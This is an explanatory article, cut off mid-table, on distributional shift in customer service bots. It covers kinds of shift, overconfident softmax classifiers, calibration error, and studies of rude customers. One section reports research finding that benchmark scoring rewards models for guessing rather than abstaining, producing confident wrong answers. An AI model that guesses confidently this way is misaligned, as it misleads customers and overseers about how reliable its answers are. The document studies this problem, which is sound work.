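# Distributional shift in customer service AI: why models fail on customers unlike those they were trained on, and how to detect it

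## What distributional shift is and how a new group of customers causes it

Distributional shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. A model learns patterns from past cases, and those patterns hold only as long as new cases resemble the old ones. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) use the stock example of a spam filter, asking whether one that took a few years to build will still work once the types of spam have changed. Customer service bots have the same problem when the customers change. A company may train its bot on conversations in which nearly every customer was polite, then open it to customers who swear at it. The bot then makes more mistakes, even though its software hasn't changed since it passed its tests.

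### How a service bot works

Service bots come in two main forms. The older one is a pipeline, and *DuIVRS-2* (2026), a paper on an automated telephone system, lists its usual parts: a component that works out what the customer wants, one that keeps track of the conversation, one that chooses the next step and one that puts that step into words. Most problems with unfamiliar customers start in the first component, which is typically a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes its task as picking the customer's intent, such as "track parcel" or "refund", from a fixed list, based on the customer's opening message. If it picks the wrong intent, the later components will handle the wrong request even if they work correctly.

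In the newer form, a large language model handles the whole conversation and calls software tools as it goes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for such bots, describes the design. The model has a policy document containing the company's rules and a set of tools that look up or change records in a database. To return a water bottle, it has to find the order, check that the rules allow a return, get the customer's confirmation, and call the return tool with the right order, item and payment method. There may be no separate step for identifying the customer's intent.

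The two forms have different weaknesses. On a standard set of air-travel enquiries, *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) found that a trained classifier was 11.8 percentage points more accurate than a prompted language model and about a thousand times faster. But on another set of requests, the classifier caught only 58.1% of those outside its list, while the language model caught 85.6%. Some companies will want to use both. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites an experiment in which a classifier passed only its uncertain cases to a language model. Together they came within about 2% of the language model's accuracy with half the delay. This works only if the classifier is uncertain when it is wrong, which is doubtful once the customers have changed.

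### Two distributions

Distributional shift means that the training distribution $P(x, y)$ differs from the deployment distribution $Q(x, y)$. Here $x$ is the input, a customer's message, and $y is the correct answer to it, such as the right intent for a classifier or the right action for a bot that calls tools. $P$ gives the probability of each pair of input and correct answer in training, and $Q$ gives its probability in use.

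Developers usually check a bot on held-out data. They set aside some of the messages they have collected, train on the rest, and count how often the bot is right on the part it has not seen. For a bot $f$, this estimates

$$A_P = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y],$$

where the last term is 1 when the bot is right and 0 when it is wrong. The company wants to know $A_Q$, the same sum with $Q$ in place of $P$. Held-out messages are a random draw from $P$, so a bigger held-out set gives a sharper estimate of $A_P$ and no information about $A_Q$.

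In the closing comments of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' book, Shai Ben-David gives an extreme example of how far accuracy on held-out data can differ from accuracy in use. Every correct answer in training is "1", and every correct answer in use is "0". The same labelling rule can produce both, provided the two sets of inputs do not overlap. A model that always answers "1" would then score 100% on held-out data and 0% in use.

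Inferring $A_Q$ from $A_P$ requires an assumption about how $P$ and $Q$ are related, and people usually assume, mostly without saying so, that they are equal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes this as an implicit contract under which most machine-learning systems are required to perform well only if the two distributions are identical, a condition it calls "difficult to check and rare in practice".

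### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the training distribution:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

In the split $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, the first factor describes how common each message is, and the second describes which answer is right for it. In the split $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, the first factor describes how common each request is, and the second describes how customers with that request word it. The standard kinds of shift occur when one factor changes and the other factor in the same split stays fixed.

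**Covariate shift** changes the mix of inputs, which statisticians call covariates, without changing the right answer to each input, so $Q(x) \neq P(x)$ but $Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$. This happens when new customers make the same requests with more insults. "Where is my parcel, you useless machine" still means "track parcel", but messages like it become more common.

**Label shift** changes the shares of the correct answers ($Q(y) \neq P(y)$) but not the mix of messages that goes with each answer ($Q(x \mid y) = P(x \mid y)$). After a bad month at the depot, for example, more customers want refunds, but they ask for them in the same words as before. This causes errors on ambiguous messages. Suppose "my parcel still isn't here" makes up 10% of the messages from people who want tracking and 20% of those from people who want a refund. If 80% of customers want tracking and 20% want a refund,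 8% of all messages are this sentence from a tracking customer and 4% are this sentence from a refund customer, so "track parcel" is the better guess. If the split moves to half and half, the figures become 5% and 10%, and "refund" is the better guess.

**Concept shift** changes the right answer to the same input, so $Q(y \mid x) \neq P(y \mid x)$. For example, "great, thanks a lot" came from satisfied customers in the training conversations, so the right response was to close the case. When a new customer writes it sarcastically because their parcel has gone missing twice, the model should open a complaint instead. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a simpler example: which articles count as local news depends on where the newspaper is.

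Definitions of concept shift vary. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, requires only that $P(y \mid x)$ change, whereas *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* also requires that the mix of inputs stay the same. Under the looser definition, the refund example would also count as concept shift, since the best answer to an ambiguous sentence flipped. It seems cleaner to keep the term for cases where customers have come to mean something else by the same words.

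Covariate shift does no harm to a model that is right about every kind of input. Amos Storkey's opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* uses the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A smoking ban changes how many people smoke but not the risk to a person with given habits, so a model that has that risk right for every kind of smoker needs no correction. But a real model is trained on many examples of common inputs and few of rare ones, and covariate shift does harm by making the rare ones common.

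In practice, these kinds of shift also occur in combination. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a broader family of shifts that includes any sequence of covariate and label shifts. It can also be impossible to tell which kind has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, in its setting, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. This is a practical problem because a company sees its new customers' messages straight away, but nobody has yet written down the correct answers to them. Amodei and colleagues object to the covariate shift assumption for this reason, calling it very strong and untestable, and worry that a system built on it could fail silently. Storkey suggests getting some correct answers from the new setting, because even a few reveal a lot about the shift.

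### A parcel company's bot

When new people start using a bot, the natural description is in terms of groups. Let $s$ stand for the group a customer belongs to. Then

$$P(x,y) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(x,y \mid s), \qquad Q(x,y) = \sum_s Q(s)\,P(x,y \mid s).$$

In this kind of shift, the proportions of the groups change while each group behaves as it did before. Storkey calls this mixture component shift, and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls it sub-population shift. *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (2025), which studies chatbots that play characters, uses "user shift" for a change in the mix of user personas. Its pilot study found that performance fell further as the shift grew.

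Suppose a parcel company has a bot that identifies the right intent for 95% of civil messages and 70% of abusive ones. In the training data, 2% of messages were abusive, so overall accuracy was $0.98 \times 95 + 0.02 \times 70 = 94.5\%$. The company then puts the bot on its complaints line, where 30% of messages are abusive, so accuracy falls to $0.70 \times 95 + 0.30 \times 70 = 87.5\%$.

| Per 10,000 messages | Training mix (2% abusive) | Complaints line (30% abusive) |
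|---|---|---|
| Errors on civil messages | 490 | 350 |
| Errors on abusive messages | 60 | 900 |
| All errors | 550 | 1,250 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 87.5% |

Errors have more than doubled, even though the model and its accuracy on each group have not changed. Abusive customers now account for 72% of errors, up from 11%. In general, the bot's accuracy is $95 - 25a$ percent, where $a$ is the share of customers who are abusive, so accuracy falls by 2.5 percentage points for every ten-point rise in that share.

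The model had this weakness from the start, but the held-out test was poorly suited to revealing it. A test set of 1,000 messages would contain about 20 abusive ones. Even if someone had scored those separately, a measured success rate of 70% would have had a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 percentage points.

The 87.5% figure also depends on the assumption that abusive customers on the complaints line write like the few in the training data. If they are ruder, or rude in a different way, the 70% may not hold. Some of their messages may be out-of-distribution inputs, which are individual inputs of a kind that was absent or very rare in training. The old test results don't show how the model handles those.

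A new group of customers can cause all three kinds of shift at once. If every abusive message contains an insult, the message shows which group the customer belongs to, and the change is just covariate shift. But both kinds of customer write "Great, thanks a lot" and mean opposite things by it, so when their proportions change, the sentence's most likely meaning changes too, which is concept shift. If the bot's input $x$ includes the earlier conversation, with its two failed deliveries, the sarcasm is much easier to recognise and the change is covariate shift again. Angry customers probably also want refunds more often, which changes how often each answer is the correct one.

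### Chance variation and deliberate attack

Two samples from the same distribution usually differ by chance. If the parcel bot gets 1,000 messages a day and 2% are abusive in the long run, it will get between about 11 and 29 abusive messages on about 95% of days. A day with 27 is therefore within normal variation, but a day with 300 is a sign of shift.

The same comparison on real text needs a measured baseline, which Seegmiller and Preum (2026) provide in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They compared sets of English messages from WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI's models, using MAUVE, a similarity score on which values near 1 mean little difference. Pairs of sets drawn at random from the whole pool averaged 0.96, the baseline expected from chance alone. Seegmiller and Preum then grouped users by how early they had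 started using the service and how much they wrote, and pairs of sets from different groups averaged 0.61.

Seegmiller and Preum also fine-tuned small language models on one group's messages and had them answer another group's. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of models tuned on the asking group's messages, and the models tuned on the other group lost about 87% of the comparisons. A slightly worse answer counts as a full loss, so this does not mean accuracy fell by 87%. The loss rate was also not proportional to the measured shift. Sets of messages from different periods were less alike (0.54) than sets from different groups, yet models tuned on older messages lost only 44% of their comparisons. This may be partly because the models they were compared with were trained on messages from the same early months as well as later ones.

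Deliberate attack differs from both. Amir Globerson and colleagues, in another chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, treat spam filtering as a game in which spammers react to the filter by changing what they write. An attacker looks for the model's weak points and adapts when the defender changes it. An abusive customer who is angry about a parcel is not choosing words to defeat a classifier, so last week's abusive messages are a fair guide to next week's. Some cases are borderline, such as customers who discover that swearing gets them through to a human and start swearing on purpose.

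Defences against attack may still help with ordinary shift. Globerson and colleagues trained a filter to withstand the loss of whichever words it relied on most. They trained it on 4,000 emails from one inbox and tested it on 7,500 from three other people's inboxes, without removing any words from the test emails. The filter was right 86.6% of the time, against 77.2% for a standard classifier.

### Where the idea comes from

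Statisticians had long known the problem as selection bias, which arises when a survey reaches some kinds of people more readily than others. The term "covariate shift" comes from *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), and Shimodaira later recalled thinking of it for the title. The paper's method weights each observation by the density of its input in the target population divided by the density in the sample. In large samples, this helps when the model is too simple to capture the true relationship. If the model has the right form, ordinary unweighted fitting is best, which is consistent with Storkey's point about smokers.

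Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues broadened the subject to dataset shift, which is any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. Their book grew out of a 2006 workshop at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference.

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed robustness to distributional shift as one of five research problems in AI safety. They wanted a model to often perform well on a new distribution, and to detect when it was performing badly. They gave the example of speech recognition systems trained on clean speech, which failed at both because they did very poorly on noisy speech and often gave high confidence to their wrong answers.

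## Why a model stays confident when it is wrong

A bot that became less confident whenever it became less accurate would be fairly safe to open to new customers, because it could pass the messages it was unsure about to staff. A change of customers would then mean more work for staff but few additional wrong refunds. The speech recognisers that Amodei and colleagues described did not lose confidence in this way, and a service bot that handles messages from abusive customers may not either. This mismatch between confidence and accuracy starts with how models are trained.

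### Training sets behaviour only where there are data

An intent classifier computes a score for every intent on its list, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the most probable intent. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to lower a penalty. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n \mid x_n),$$

where $p(y_n \mid x_n)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer for training message $n$. A message costs 0.01 if the model gives the correct intent 99%, and 4.6 if it gives it 1%. Confident errors are expensive, so training removes most of them.

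The training loss covers only the training messages. If none of those is an insult, two models that agree on all of them but disagree on every insult have the same loss, so the loss can't distinguish between them. Both models will still answer an insult, because the calculation accepts any input. That answer is an extrapolation, a by-product of weights fitted to other messages.

Rare messages have only a small effect on training. If 2% of training messages are abusive, a change that lowers the penalty by 0.01 on each civil message reduces the average penalty even if it adds 0.4 on each abusive one. Pretraining on web text helps only partly. A large language model has processed many insults, but the company's own examples, which link messages to its intents, may contain almost none.

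### What softmax confidence measures

The formula that turns scores into probabilities is the softmax. With scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ intents, the probability of intent $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}},$$

and the model's confidence is the largest of these. With two intents the formula reduces to $p_1 = 1/(1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)})$, which depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

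Confidence therefore measures how far one intent's score is ahead of the others, not how familiar the message is. Scores of 12 and 10 give the top intent 88%, and so do scores of −8 and −10. Unusually low scores for every intent might be a useful warning that a message is odd, but the softmax discards that information. The probabilities must also add up to 100%, so the listed intents get all of it even when a message such as "I hope your depot floods" matches none of them.

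Training also keeps widening the gap after the model has the right answer, because a wider gap lowers the loss. On a correctly classified message, widening the gap from 2 to 10 cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.00005. The weights that produce these large gaps on familiar messages then produce them on unfamiliar ones too.

### ReLU networks far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that one class of network becomes nearly certain of its predictions when it extrapolates far enough from its training data. These networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a straight-line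 function of the input.

Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a larger and larger number $\alpha$. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the path eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the score of class $k$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants for that region. The gap between two scores then grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Ignoring the constants $a_k$, a gap of 2 becomes a gap of 20 at ten times the distance, and 88% confidence becomes all but 100%.

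The theorem states that for almost every $x$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is an $\alpha$ at which some class has a confidence of at least $1-\epsilon$. It requires that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. "Almost every" excludes directions in which the leading scores grow at exactly the same rate.

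The theorem also needs inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly cover images, because pixel values are bounded. Nor does it directly cover text, because a message is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary and a bot accepts only so many of them. The number of possible inputs is therefore finite, and none is arbitrarily far from the training data. Modern language models also use operations, such as attention and normalisation, that are not piecewise linear. For a service bot, the theorem illustrates what can happen when nothing in a model brings its scores closer together as inputs move away from the training data. It does not guarantee that an abusive message will get a confident answer.

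It rules out temperature scaling as a simple fix for the networks it covers. Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant $T$ before the softmax. This shrinks the gaps between scores, but a gap that grows without limit still grows without limit after the division.

A classifier can be built or trained to be less confident far from its training data. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to stored training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from those examples. They also trained ordinary networks with added noise images and a penalty for any confident answer to them. Confidence fell on the noise and on unrelated sets of photographs, while error on the original task stayed similar. This supports the explanation that networks stay confident in unfamiliar regions because the training loss doesn't penalise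 confidence there. With the simplest version of this training, networks still gave confident answers to images very close to the noise. To fix this, the researchers had to search around each noise image for the one that drew the most confident answer and train on that.

### Courtesy words as a shortcut

The message "Where is my parcel, you useless machine" is not far from the training data in any geometric sense, because most of its words are ordinary. If a model is confidently wrong about it, the more likely cause is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that work on test data drawn from the training distribution but fail on data from a different one. In its simplest example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom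 left and moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, so its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

Natural data contain similar regularities. Image classifiers have missed cows on beaches because the cows in their training photographs mostly stood on grass. Geirhos and colleagues also report that BERT, an early pretrained language model, picked the correct line of argument in one dataset more often than chance by detecting the word "not". They point out that training with cross-entropy loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

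In a service bot trained on polite customers, "please" and "thanks" could be that predictor. Suppose a classifier has to separate equal numbers of "track parcel" and "complaint" messages, using only whether a message contains a courtesy word and whether it contains "where". In training, 95% of tracking requests and 15% of complaints contain a courtesy word, while 60% of tracking requests and 30% of complaints contain "where". Assume the two features are independent within each intent.

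A blunt "Where is my parcel" has "where" but no courtesy word. That combination occurs in $0.05 \times 0.60 = 3\%$ of tracking requests and $0.85 \times 0.30 = 25.5\%$ of complaints. The classifier therefore labels the message a complaint with $25.5/(25.5+3) = 89\%$ confidence.

The new customers in this example are blunt. They use courtesy words in only 5% of messages, whatever they are asking for, and use "where" as often as the old customers did.

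| Message contains | Classifier's answer | Confidence | Right for old customers | Right for blunt customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy word and "where" | Track parcel | 93% | 93% | 67% |
| Courtesy word only | Track parcel | 78% | 78% | 36% |
| "Where" only | Complaint | 89% | 89% | 33% |
| Neither | Complaint | 97% | 97% | 64% |
| All messages | | 90% (old), 93% (blunt) | 90% | 50% |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, the same as tossing a coin, while average confidence rises from 90% to 93%. Confidence rises because the blunt customers' messages mostly lack courtesy words, and in training that was strong evidence of a complaint. The answer column depends entirely on courtesy words. A classifier that ignored them and used only "where" would have scored 65% on both groups, but lower than one that relied on courtesy words on any held-out test.

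The kind of shift depends on the model's input, as it did with the sarcastic "great, thanks a lot". This is covariate shift if the input is the full message, but concept shift if the input is the two features the classifier uses.

### Calibration and its error measure

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy at every level, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The toy classifier was perfectly calibrated on its old customers. The usual measure of the failure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into $S$ buckets by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bucket, and averages the differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

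$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{S} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

Suppose the parcel company's bot, which is right on 95% of civil messages and 70% of abusive ones, reports 95% confidence on all of them. Its ECE is then 0 on civil messages and 0.25 on abusive ones. Of every 10,000 messages on the complaints line, 3,000 are abusive. At 95% confidence, the company would expect 150 errors on those 3,000, but the bot makes 900. If the company sends messages to a person only when confidence is below 80%, a person will see none of those 900.

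On held-out data, with 2% abusive messages, the bot's ECE is 0.005, which looks excellent. On the complaints line it is 0.075.

ECE can also hide errors that cancel out. If the bot still had 95% confidence in every answer but was right on 98% of civil messages and 88% of abusive ones, its accuracy on the complaints line would be exactly 95% and its ECE would be zero, even though it was overconfident on abusive messages, so it makes sense to calculate ECE for each group separately. A low ECE also doesn't mean the model is useful. If 60% of customers want tracking, a bot that answers "track parcel" to everything with 60% confidence has an ECE of zero.

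A single confidence figure per answer may be too narrow a measure for bots that call tools. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that language models have calibration failures well beyond those such metrics capture, particularly in agents that repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence, check a result or ask for help. A bot could be realistically confident that a customer wants a refund and still be far too ready to issue it without checking the order.

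Shift can also make a model underconfident. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, works through an example caused by label shift. Suppose 20% of the parcel company's customers want refunds, and the bot correctly gives a certain message a 60% chance (odds of 3 to 2) of being a refund request. If refund requests rise to half of all messages, the odds increase fourfold to 6 to 1. Such a message is now a refund request 86% of the time, but the bot still reports 60%. This kind of error mostly causes unnecessary hand-overs, whereas overconfidence on abusive messages lets mistakes through.

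### How calibration decays as shift grows

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the standard early study, compared ways of estimating confidence on images, text and advertising data. It distorted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew, for every method tested. ECE across the distorted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was as follows.

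| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax confidence | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling was the best of the three at the lower quartile, but its error was eight times as large at the upper quartile. This is expected because developers choose $T$ on held-out data from the training distribution. On the advertising data, where Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by randomly replacing categories, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities) than no correction.

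The ensemble averaged the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points. Separately trained networks agree on inputs that resemble their training data but often give different predictions on unfamiliar ones, so averaging lowers confidence where they disagree. The ensemble performed best overall, and about five networks gave most of the benefit. But if all ten had learned the same courtesy-word shortcut, they would agree on the wrong answer, and averaging would not lower their confidence.

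These were image and click classifiers from 2019, so they provide little direct evidence about a current language model. The problem has persisted in recent experiments on language models, although these mostly use small open models and change the questions rather than the customers. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters to report their confidence more accurately on mathematics problems, then tested them on science and general-knowledge questions. Calibration improved on two of the three new question sets, but clear deviations remained, and *CALIBER* describes calibration outside the training distribution as still challenging. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on easy science questions and tested it on harder ones and on two other question sets. Its own method kept calibration effective on these tests, which suggests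 that the loss of calibration depends partly on how developers fine-tune a model and that they can reduce it.

A correction can also fail in the new setting. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted confidence estimates on mathematics problems in some languages and tested them on problems in other languages. The paper's main method cut average ECE from 0.14 for raw token probabilities to 0.08. But a variant that did very well on familiar data was worse than the raw probabilities on a different set of mathematics problems, much as temperature scaling had been on the advertising data.

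### Token probability, stated confidence and fluent tone

"Confidence" can mean three different things for a language model, whereas a classifier has one obvious confidence number. A company can easily check one of the three while relying on another.

**Token probability** is the softmax probability the model assigns to each token it writes. It is the closest equivalent of a classifier's confidence, but it applies to a particular wording, so "Your refund is on its way" and "We've sent your refund" split the probability even though they give the customer the same information. Some providers don't expose these probabilities.

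There is good reason to expect token probabilities to be calibrated after pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low on one side of a threshold, simply rescaling them would lower the cross-entropy loss, so training should already have removed the discrepancy. The paper also reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* reports that larger models tend to be better calibrated before reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, but that this training harms calibration at any size. Service bots normally run on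 models that have had this training. The argument from the loss also applies only to text like the pretraining data, so it doesn't show that a model will be calibrated for a new group of customers.

**Stated confidence** is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with token probability in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135. Models tuned to follow instructions had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) for stated confidence (0.287) than their untuned versions (0.191), so the tuning that makes a model usable as an assistant was associated with less reliable stated confidence.

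In one of their experiments, which resembles the case of an abusive customer, they put hostile remarks before the question, such as telling the model that its last answer was full of mistakes or that it knew nothing about logic. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, average stated confidence rose slightly, from 8.43 to 8.61 out of 10, and its correlation with token probability fell from 0.27 to 0.15. Praise and irrelevant sentences about talking to a toaster had similar effects, so the cause may be any unexpected text before the question rather than hostility itself.

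A model's confidence also depends on whose answer it is judging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found better calibration when the same answer appeared in the user's message than when it appeared as the model's own. A developer could therefore ask for a confidence score in a separate step, presenting the bot's draft reply as someone else's.

**Fluent tone** is the confidence a customer perceives, and it is the least informative of the three. Grammar, spelling and politeness follow regular patterns that a model learns from millions of examples, but the correct refund for a particular order does not, so a bot can state the wrong amount in a perfect sentence. Later training may add to the effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward models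 trained on their ratings inherit the preference.

### Why training rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain more generally why language models answer when they should hold back, starting with pretraining. A model that generates answers can also classify them as valid or invalid, by checking whether it gives them a high probability. They prove that a calibrated model generates errors at a rate at least about twice its error rate on this classification task. When facts follow no pattern, the model has no way to classify answers reliably, so errors are unavoidable. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They also list distributional shift as a source of error, and give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. A model used to the common version of the riddle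 may get this one wrong.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with even a small chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose the ones that guess.

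The remedy they propose is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, guessing pays only when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > t.$$

The break-even confidence is 50% when the penalty is 1 point, 75% when it is 3 and 90% when it is 9.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, adds experiments. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. In another experiment, four leading models of late 2025 answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from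 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when one point was deducted per error.

This is good evidence that common scoring methods penalise caution. It is weaker evidence that they cause overconfidence, because the experiments changed the prompts and scoring of finished models rather than training new ones under different rules. Guessing and overconfidence are also separate faults. A model could assign its answer a well-calibrated probability of 30% and still state it without hedging, because unhedged answers score better. The token probability could then still be used to flag the answer as doubtful, and only the wording would be misleading.

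A company can create the same incentive if it chooses between bots by task success rate (the share of conversations in which the bot completes what the customer asked for) and counts a hand-over to a person as a failure. A bot that guesses at an unclear, angry message will then score higher than one that passes it on. More capable models reduce the number of such guesses but can't eliminate them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, points out that some questions are unanswerable at any level of ability. "When will my lost parcel turn up?" is probably one of them.

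### Does confidence fall when the customers change?

Confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs, which is one reason to think the danger is smaller than it has seemed so far. Ovadia and colleagues trained a small text classifier on newsgroup posts about ten topics, then tested it on posts about ten other topics and on sentences from an unrelated collection. Most methods spread their probabilities most evenly on the unrelated sentences, less evenly on the new topics and least evenly on the familiar ones, so they were less confident on less familiar text, as they should be. But only the ensembles were consistently less certain on the new topics, and in the same paper most methods gave confident answers to images of a completely different kind from those in training.

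Calibration depends on whether confidence falls as far as accuracy does. If the parcel bot had reported 88% confidence on abusive messages instead of 95%, its confidence would have fallen by 7 points and its accuracy by 25. Confidence would then carry some information and might help to pick out unfamiliar messages, but an answer given with 88% confidence would still be much less reliable for an abusive message than for a civil one.

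The other reason is that large pretrained models cope better with change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, reports that their broad training data give them some resilience to mild covariate shift, though performance can drop abruptly after a severe shift, such as a move to another language or to highly specialised jargon. Ordinary swearing in English is presumably mild by that standard. Experiments on tone are consistent with this. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) put exam questions to three models in different tones. Accuracy was higher with neutral or very polite wording than with very rude wording in 27 of 36 comparisons, but most of the differences were not statistically significant, and one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant effect. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) found that the best tone varied by model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash doing best under threats. These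 tests changed only the tone and kept the question clear. Real angry customers may also leave out the order number or use sarcasm, so the results probably understate the difficulty.

Size also seems to help with calibration. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found a larger model better calibrated than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A developer can also change a bot's calibration by changing how long it reasons. In the same study, Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044 when it answered directly, 0.104 after a little written reasoning and 0.015 after a lot.

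However, Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the width of their image networks did not improve calibration under medium or strong shift. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, report that modern language models are still brittle on data unlike their training data, and that the established corrections handle only observable differences. In the parcel company's case, a message shows the customer's rudeness but may not mention the two failed deliveries behind it.

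The most capable models have some usable sense of their own uncertainty, but they still guess too often. When Kalai and colleagues told the four late-2025 models that a wrong answer on SimpleQA would lose them the equivalent of 3 or 9 points, the models abstained more often. All four still guessed so often that they ended with negative scores, lower than if they had abstained on every question. SimpleQA tests obscure facts, not unfamiliar customers, so this is only indirect evidence about abusive messages, but it is a reason not to assume that a stronger model will abstain when it should.

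## What rude and impatient customers do to service bots

Rudeness changed language models' accuracy on exam questions only a little, but service conversations give a bot more chances to fail because they take many turns and end in an action such as a booking or a refund. To measure the effect, several teams have given bots the same task twice, once from an ordinary customer and once from a difficult one. The right outcome is the same both times, so any fall in the success rate beyond chance must come from the customer's behavior.

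### Polite conversations rewritten rudely

*Are Current Task-oriented Dialogue Systems Able to Satisfy Impolite Users?* (Hu, Lee and Chen, 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind. The experiment began with MultiWOZ 2.2, a standard collection of conversations in which people book hotels, trains, taxis and restaurants around Cambridge. A politeness classifier rated 99% of the customers' messages as polite. The classifier was trained on requests on Wikipedia, so the figure is rough, but a system trained on MultiWOZ has clearly seen very few rude customers.

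Eight native English speakers then rewrote 1,573 of the conversations, a total of 10,667 messages, in a rude style. They read each conversation from the start and imagined themselves in roles such as a sarcastic person in a bad mood, or a customer asking for the third time after getting wrong information. They were told to change the tone but keep the content. They rated one another's messages an average of 1.96 out of 5 for politeness and 4.68 for keeping the content. "Please", "thank" and "thanks" were among the 20 most common keywords in the originals. In the rewrites, "hurry" and "fast" made the list and the courtesy words didn't, so a classifier that relied on courtesy words would perform poorly.

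Six systems, among the best of their time, answered both versions. All of them had learned from MultiWOZ and none from rude customers.

| System | Success rate, original | Success rate, rude | Fall in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 56.6% | 51.3% | 7.5% |
| LABES | 59.1% | 53.0% | 8.2% |
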